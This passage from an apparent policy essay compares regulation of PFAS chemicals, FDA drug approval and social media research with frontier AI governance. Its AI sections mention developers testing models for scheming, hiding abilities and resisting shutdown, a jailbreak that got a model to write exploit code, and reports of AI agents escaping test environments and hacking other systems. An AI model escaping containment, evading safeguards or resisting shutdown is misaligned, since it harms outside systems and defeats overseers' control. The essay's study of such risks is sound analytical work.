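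Courts have been more divided on other PFAS rules. On 18 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the law on cleaning up polluted sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026). In an earlier case, the EPA traced PFAS in a pesticide to plastic containers treated by a company called Inhance. It treated the process as a "significant new use" and ordered Inhance to stop making PFAS in this way. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders, reasoning that a use is not new just because the EPA did not know about it, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* (2024). On that reading, a company that has kept a practice from the regulator for long enough is better protected than one that discloses it.

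The EPA still lacks a full account of who has made PFAS and for what purposes. It issued a rule in October 2023 to collect this information but has since postponed the reporting more than once. *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) discusses the rule's uncertain status. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a bill that would have brought the deadline forward (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican who supported it.

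### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also has its own safety code. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched the code, Responsible Care, the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to agree to its principles on pollution, accidents and openness with the public. DuPont was a member when it found PFOA in a local water supply at levels above the company's own limit.

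In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the code worked. They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to a federal register. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type.

Companies with worse-than-expected emissions were more likely to be members. Members' plants got cleaner, but after the code began they improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox pointed to the lack of penalties. The association did not send in outside inspectors or expel companies that ignored the code, so a poor performer could benefit from the group's reputation without following the code.

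Later research found benefits as well as harms. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and found in 2013 that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a second study that year, they found that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. Both results could be right, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and draws public attention, whereas releasing a little more of a toxic gas does the company almost no harm.

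Howard's review gives an older example of the same problem. After a deadly smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948, DuPont tried to improve how it handled waste across the company. The effort failed because division managers would not install equipment that did not pay for itself. Howard argues that the federal rules DuPont opposed would have solved this by imposing the same costs on its competitors.

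### The safety frameworks of AI companies

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, looked among American federal agencies for useful models for an AI regulator. They scored each agency on five measures, including how many restrictions its rules contain and how many of its staff have doctorates. The EPA came first, with almost twice the score of the runner-up, though they warn that a high score is a reason to study an agency rather than to copy it. The score covers everything the EPA does, including its rules on air pollution, which are much stronger than those on chemicals. Despite its expertise, the agency could order very few chemical tests under the 1976 Act.

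The federal government has even less authority over new AI models than the EPA had over new solvents, since no federal statute requires developers to give notice 90 days before building a model. Many of the rules for dangerous models are in the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to write one. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have since done so, although xAI missed its own deadline and published its final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4.

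Like Responsible Care, the frameworks began as voluntary promises without penalties, but they differ in that each company writes its own and can change it. The three leading developers have all made some parts of theirs stricter and others looser.

| | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before establishing that the model needed them; promised regular risk reports in February 2026 | Dropped its promise in February 2026 to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance |
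| Google DeepMind | Added manipulation of people, and models that resist shutdown, in September 2025 | Said in February 2025 that it might adopt some safeguards only if other developers did |
| OpenAI | Began studying whether models hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, in April 2025 | Stopped treating persuasion as a tracked danger in April 2025, and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |

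Companies have loosened their promises mostly because of competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the public may be no safer if a less careful rival takes the lead. This argument is reasonable, and DuPont's division managers made it too. It implies that the promises that hurt a company's business most will not last unless the law binds every company to them.

Frameworks also focused at first on models that companies release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) urged companies to extend them to models used only internally. Developers would test a model for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share, before staff start to use it. They would also share the results with selected government agencies.

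Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a full safety report. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it had kept them, and no authority had the power to settle the dispute.

California changed this for large developers in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. These developers must now follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the law's first public test, within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models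 that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

A company that writes its own rules can benefit from making them vague. It can also change a rule it would otherwise break, because SB 53 allows a developer to amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

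## Medicines and proof of safety before sale

Congress gave the FDA more power over new medicines in 1938 than it gave the EPA over new chemicals in 1976. A drug company had to test its product and show the government the results before selling it. Two disasters led to the American system of drug approval, which some people now propose as a model for frontier AI.

### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

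Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could inspect medicines and remove some of them from sale, but they could not stop a new one from reaching patients. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients took as tablets or powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. Of the 353 people known to have taken the mixture, 105 died, 34 of them children.

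The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. Its legal case was that the company had called the product an "elixir", which meant that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company.

A cheap test on animals would have revealed the hazard. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the maker of a new drug to submit safety test reports to the government. Sales could begin after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review. Like the EPA later, the FDA lost its chance to object if it did not act in time, but it had test results on which to base its decision.

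### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a graduate student she had helped show that the solvent in Massengill's elixir was the poison.

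Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was weak and that many of the doctors' reports read like testimonials. She sent the application back as incomplete shortly before the 60 days ran out. Each time the company resubmitted it, she asked for more data, which restarted the clock. Company staff contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for a decision. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

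The 1938 Act kept thalidomide off the American market only because an FDA reviewer kept meeting her deadlines. The Act did much less to protect people who took the drug in trials. Richardson-Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients as an experimental drug. The company did not have to tell the FDA about these trials, and many of the doctors kept poor records. The FDA later counted 17 American babies injured by the drug, including some whose mothers had obtained it abroad.

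Congress amended the law in October 1962. A company now had to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA could stop the test. The FDA also had to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. To win approval, the company had to prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

The requirement to prove that drugs work had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and worthless medicines since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal revived his stalled bill. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that FDA reviewers had developed much of the method for judging whether drugs worked before Congress required that proof.

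### From the first human test to the label

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug on people. It may begin those tests after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but a separate ethics board must also approve the plan.

In phase 1, researchers usually test the drug in 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works and for common side effects. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

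The company then files an application that may run to hundreds of thousands of pages. FDA statisticians often rerun the analysis using individual patients' data. The agency aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them. If it approves the drug, it also approves the label, which gives doctors the dose, the conditions the drug treats and the risks found in the trials. The company may not advertise the drug for any other condition.

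Drug companies pay for most of this research, as Ethyl paid for Kehoe's. But Ethyl decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough, while a drug company has to satisfy an agency that saw the trial plan in advance. The company therefore cannot easily change the question afterwards or hide a trial that went badly.

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, calls this combination of compulsory experiments and a veto "approval regulation". The veto matters more than the legal duty to experiment. For drugs approved in 2008, the FDA and the companies agreed on 85 further studies to be done after approval. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, according to a study Carpenter cites. Much the same firms had reliably finished their trials before approval, when they could not sell a drug until they did.

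Several other conditions help premarket review work. The trigger for review is clear, because a company must apply before it markets a drug. The product is a particular molecule, so the pills sold have the same active ingredient as the pills tested. Doctors can count harms such as deaths, heart attacks and liver damage. Companies also expect to submit more drugs to the FDA, and Carpenter argues that this gives even a very profitable company a reason to behave well.

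The example based on Polinsky and Shavell's model shows how strongly a veto encourages testing. Under mandatory disclosure, a test gains the firm nothing, because an untested product still sells for $70. An untested product earns nothing under pre-market approval. A test is then worth $45 to the firm, even if the regulator rejects the product after a bad result, because the firm has an even chance of a good result and a $90 price.

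But if the test costs the equivalent of $50 per unit sold, the firm will drop the product. Buyers then lose a product that, even untested, was worth $70 to them on average.

### What proof costs

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that loss in 1973. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, and concluded that the amendments explained the whole fall. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

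Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in countries without such a law. Many of the lost drugs may also have been minor variations on existing ones. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that, between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than American law must explain much of the fall, but the larger drop in the United States suggests that the amendments also substantially reduced the number of new drugs per dollar.

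The benefits were probably larger than Peltzman thought. He inferred from sales figures that few drugs sold before 1962 had been ineffective. But when the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, they judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

The pharmacologist William Wardell identified another drawback, which became known as the drug lag. He found that British patients often got new drugs, including beta blockers for heart disease, years before Americans did. Some Americans died who would have lived if the drugs had been approved earlier. But practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain that the FDA had never approved, damaged patients' eyes and abdominal tissue, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

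Officials have a reason to err towards delay, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the patients who died for want of a good one. AIDS patients made the harm of delay visible in the late 1980s by protesting outside the FDA. In 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. It accepts surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a shrinking tumour, that stand in for longer survival. The same year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The FDA now approves most new drugs before European regulators do, so much of the lag came from how it ran its reviews, which it could fix while still requiring proof.

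For AI, the harm from delay depends on how fast models go out of date. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and by November it was selling Fable 5.2. A ten-month review of Fable 5 would still have been running then.

### What an "FDA for AI" would approve

In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime for AI to the US Senate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the power of technology companies, was more doubtful. It thought the FDA's approach best suits particular applications, where a regulator can test whether the product does what its maker promises. Regulators already do this for some medical software. For the underlying model, the institute saw "potentially intractable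 challenges" in identifying every possible harm in advance.

A regulator would first have to define the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong filters that block dangerous requests and Mythos has fewer. Approving the model alone would ignore the filters, on which much of its safety depends. If the regulator approved the model and filters together, it would have to decide what happens when the filters change, as Fable's did within three weeks of its release. Customers also adapt models. Carpenter warns that counting every adaptation as a new product would give the regulator too many to examine properly, while counting none would let dangerous ones escape review. Models that help to build other models make the problem worse.

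It is also hard to say which companies such a regulator would cover. The AI Now Institute notes that if developing an AI system internally counts, Walmart is an AI company. A computing-power threshold like California's limits coverage to a few developers. Carpenter thinks approval works better with a small number of large firms that the regulator can watch closely. But critics of licensing worry about this concentration, and an article from the think tank AEI argues that a licence would protect existing firms from new competitors.

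Measuring the harm from an AI model is even harder. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This works because the trial patients resemble later patients and take the same drug. An AI company can run a million test prompts, but attackers will search for prompts it did not try, so its test results can't limit the estimated rate of harm in the same way.

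Carpenter uses a standard insurance model to show why the expected harm from frontier AI is hard to estimate. If harmful events happen at a rate of λ a year and the average event does harm *Y*, the expected harm over *t* years is λ × *t* × *Y*. Doctors can estimate both how often a drug damages the liver and how much harm that does. Researchers can count how often testers get past the safeguards of an AI model that might help somebody attack a power grid, but they have little basis for estimating how much damage would follow. Past incidents may be a poor guide, because future ones could do more harm than any so far.

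Carpenter suggests that successful jailbreaks might serve as a surrogate endpoint, as tumour size does in cancer trials. But jailbreaks vary widely in importance. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a common scale that would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such a scale, but would want someone other than the developers to set the passing score.

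Medicine also began without good measurements. Carpenter writes that pharmacologists needed a century or more to learn what can go wrong with most drugs and how often. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that governments often have to regulate to get evidence, so waiting for better evidence can be a mistake. Drug law partly supports this argument, because much of the modern method of drug trials developed under the 1938 Act. But in 1938 the FDA could already ask for a simple animal test that would have revealed the danger behind the most recent disaster, whereas nobody has a comparable test for the catastrophes people fear most from AI.

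In the United States, requiring approval before release could conflict with free-speech law, a problem that hardly arises with medicines. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that because AI models produce text, requiring approval for them resembles an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to AI models. The AI Now Institute notes that since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would need to define a new regulator's powers clearly.

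Carpenter leaves open whether approval could work for AI. A government could begin by requiring developers to register their models and report certain facts. It would then learn how good the reports are and how many developers evade the requirements before deciding whether to add compulsory tests or a veto.

### Permission to experiment

Approval before sale does not address hazards that arise during development, including theft and those from a company's internal use of its models. An abandoned drug sits on a shelf, as Carpenter notes, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it. Several American laws do regulate products at the experimental stage.

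| Product | Permission to experiment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The company sends the FDA its data and plan, and waits 30 days | An ethics board must agree; patients must normally give informed consent; the company must report serious unexpected reactions |
| Pesticides | The EPA generally requires a permit for field trials on more than 10 acres | A fixed amount, area and period |
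| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration issues an experimental certificate | No paying passengers; generally no flights over crowded areas |
| Industrial chemicals | None for small quantities used in research | A qualified person must supervise; the company must warn workers of known risks |

Most of these rules allow experiments but limit how many people they can hurt. The rule for industrial chemicals relies on small quantities and a closed laboratory. Frontier AI developers have had the same freedom as chemical researchers, although a model with internet access is less contained than a chemical in a laboratory. Anthropic set its own 24-hour test period for Mythos Preview, whereas a drug company must wait 30 days before starting human trials, and the FDA can block them.

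The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the internal tests in which AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover these incidents, even though the agents affected other people's computers.

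However, an agent that breaks into a real company's system arguably falls outside the exemption, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development as well as use. But those duties apply to models on the market, and a developer could argue that the model in the test had not yet been released. No court has ruled on the question. Congress closed a similar gap for medicines in 1962, after the thalidomide trials.

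### The American pre-release framework

No US law requires approval of AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary process. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and the order did not invoke any.

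Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

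The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied evidence only verbally. The company argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it withdrawn. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but outsiders can check the result on other companies' models.

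The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, so users lost some useful service, a small example of the kind of loss Peltzman tried to measure. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models.

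OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

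Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said it covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. It exempts American models that anyone can download, although developers cannot recall them after release. Industry executives said skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

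Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result "de facto licensing". His *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used a similar description in June. This description seems fair for the leading companies' closed models, because a firm that has watched the government shut off a competitor's best product has good reason to treat a request as an order.

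The framework creates a veto in practice, but it has few of the rules that make a veto predictable in drug approval. A drug company knows what evidence the law requires. If the FDA turns its drug down, the agency must explain why, and the company can ask for a hearing and go to court. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model to help a competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make it hard to find out.

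Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The June order gives developers no such process. Its final section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

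## Social media and data that only the firm holds

Social media companies experiment on their users every day, and in most countries they need no regulator's permission, whereas a drug company must show the FDA its plan before it tests a new product on people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Some saw fewer positive posts from their friends and then used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about one word in a thousand. A university with a few hundred volunteers could not have detected such a small effect. The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014, which gave companies a reason to keep later experiments private.

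Of the five commercial hazards, social media is the most like frontier AI. Both are software that runs mainly on the company's own computers, and the company can change it for everybody overnight. For example, a study of Instagram that ended in 2019 could not cover Reels, its short-video feed, which launched in 2020. The company also sees what every user does. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a platform collects data about its effects as part of its daily business. 3M, by contrast, had to dose monkeys to learn what PFOS did. A platform can also switch a feature off for half its users and compare the two halves, which no outsider can do.

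### What Haugen copied

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager leaving Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The company renamed itself Meta that October.

*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reviewed all 19 studies of harm to young users in the documents that accompanied her complaint to the commission. The company's researchers made 70 distinct recommendations in those studies.

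The most famous slide, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It summarised a survey that asked teenagers whether Instagram made various problems better or worse. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had trouble with their body image, and that on the other 11 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

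The reply described the slide accurately, but the survey is weak evidence for either side because it had no comparison group and people are poor judges of what causes their moods. Like DuPont's seven births, the result was mainly a good reason to run a better study.

The company tested one possible remedy, Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts in the hope that users would compare themselves with others less. In May 2021 Facebook and Instagram made this an optional setting and left the counts visible by default, so it protected only users who turned it on.

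### The documents that came out in court

Haugen chose which documents to copy, so they show what one worried employee thought important. Court discovery has since produced many more. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes how lawsuits in one federal and one state court in California uncovered documents that embarrassed several technology companies.

One filing concerned Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and privately blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. One staff member insisted that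 the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Firstpost reports that another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers.

According to LegalReader, Meta replied that Mercury was a pilot that had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they already believe it is bad for them, they may report feeling better whether or not they do. This is a real flaw, but published experiments of this kind share it, and it is a reason to design a better study rather than to stop. Meta also accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. Plaintiffs' lawyers do choose the most damaging passages, so a filing is a poor guide to how typical those passages are.

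In a later internal study, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled three months of the posts that Instagram had shown them. Posts that Meta called "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of those shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, compared with 3.3% of those shown to the rest. The researchers noted that they could not tell which came first. Instagram may have made these teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have sought out such posts. Meta could have tested which explanation was right by randomly changing what the app recommended.

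Documents unsealed in October 2026 suggest why such studies were rare. Meta had copied its lawyers into sensitive correspondence and claimed that the correspondence was therefore confidential, but the judge disagreed. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, reports that Meta's researchers complained that lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health, and asked whether a study with questions only about positive outcomes would win approval. Staff also discussed working with the National Academies of Sciences on a review of the subject, hoping to "greatly shape" its questions.

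O'Connor, a philosopher of science who has co-written two papers on industry influence, thinks the lawyers feared what the studies would find. They may also have worried about children's privacy. If O'Connor is right, their fear fits the danger in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where a firm that may have to reveal bad results prefers not to test.

Leaks can increase that fear. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a jury in Tennessee that the company should keep its user research private because a famous leak had shown how people would misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The one-in-three slide is some evidence for his view. The same month, lawyers for 29 states told another court that Meta had covered up research showing Instagram to be addictive for teenagers (Kerr 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*).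 Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in a trial over social media addiction that it was "news to me" that employees had limited the teen safety data he saw (Bell 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If they did, the head of Instagram, like Meta's regulators, lacked data that others in the company held.

### Does social media harm teenagers?

In American government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year more than doubled between 2010 and 2021. By 2021, nearly all girls that age had smartphones. Scientists disagree about whether the two are connected.

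The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote the 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, thinks social media is harming young people. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations. Some of the best evidence on their side comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

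Experiments also point towards some harm. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave one of the two platforms before the 2020 American election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only the first week. The effect for Instagram was 0.041, and women under 25 seemed to account for most of it. Meta employees were among the co-authors, so the company did help publish a result much like Mercury's, but more than four years after the experiment. All the participants were adults, however.

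On the other side, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt objects that this lumps television together with Instagram, and boys together with girls. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media and found no average effect distinguishable from zero. Rausch and Haidt argued in a commentary that nobody should rely on his analysis, partly because it mixed single-day breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks. In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Meta had hoped to shape such a review, but that does not prove that it did.

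Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two sides are. Suppose that distress follows a bell curve and that 10% of teenagers are distressed enough to count as depressed. If everyone's distress rises by 0.06 standard deviations, the share becomes about 11%, which would mean hundreds of thousands of extra cases in the United States. A "tiny" effect can therefore matter a great deal. But doubling the share to 20% would take a rise of 0.44 standard deviations, about seven times as much.

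Haidt's larger claim is therefore true only if social media causes harms that these experiments miss, which it may. Years of use might do damage that six weeks away cannot undo. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own also still lives among friends who use it, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. A company could test for the effect of friends' use by changing the app for whole schools or towns at once. Outsiders have to wait for an event such as Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025.

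The evidence so far suggests that social media does a small amount of harm on average, and probably more to some girls and young women. It does not prove Haidt's explanation of the national trend.

Meta has made this dispute harder to settle. In March 2023, according to minutes unsealed in October 2026, its staff discussed how to "get the academic community to disavow Haidt" and considered a "whisper strategy" against him. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that it is unclear whether Meta acted on these ideas. Reporters soon became suspicious of Haidt's academic critics. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, reports that the psychologist Candice Odgers and the statistician Andrew Gelman both denied that Meta had ever approached them about him.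 In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) wrote that scholars in the field face such accusations whenever their research is politically inconvenient. Readers now have more trouble telling independent criticism from paid criticism, although a company's plan to recruit critics does not make the critics wrong.

### Industry ties in the science

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how much social media research is independent of industry. They collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. "Recently" meant within the period covered by the journal's rules on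 competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

By this definition, 49% of the papers had a tie, but a reader who checked the authors' employers, the acknowledgements and the funding statements could have found one in only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of funding and collaboration.

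The definition is broad enough to count a biologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago, even if the new paper is about Twitter. Journals have good reason to want that disclosed, but it is a much weaker tie than the lead industry paying Kehoe's salary. The search also missed a lot. When the researchers checked the published CVs of academics who had edited these papers, public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors.

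Among the five subject groups, industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on platform dynamics, or how networks and platform features shape what spreads. Papers on mental health had such ties about as often as the collection as a whole. The pattern fits a worry that companies steer attention from the product to its users, much as the tobacco industry funded research on heredity.

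The study compared the subjects of papers, not their results, so it does not show that any finding was biased. It also cannot show why the subjects differ. Companies may have changed what scientists study, chosen scientists who already studied what suited them, or refused to share the data needed to study platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They have not released their dataset, saying it would identify individuals, so other researchers cannot easily check how they classified the ties.

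### How outsiders lost access

In the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers download large amounts of data through an API, an interface that one program uses to request data from another. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an academic's app. Platforms then restricted access, and at first they had a good privacy argument for doing so.

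The later closures are harder to justify on privacy grounds. CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2016, showed which public posts were spreading. Journalists used it to show that partisan and misleading posts often did best. Meta shut it down in August 2024 and offered a replacement only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excluded most newsrooms. Twitter (now X) had let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and it ended free access the following spring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the company told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

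The NYU Ad Observatory collected data from users instead of asking Facebook for it. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to do so. An official at the commission publicly replied that the agreement did not require this.

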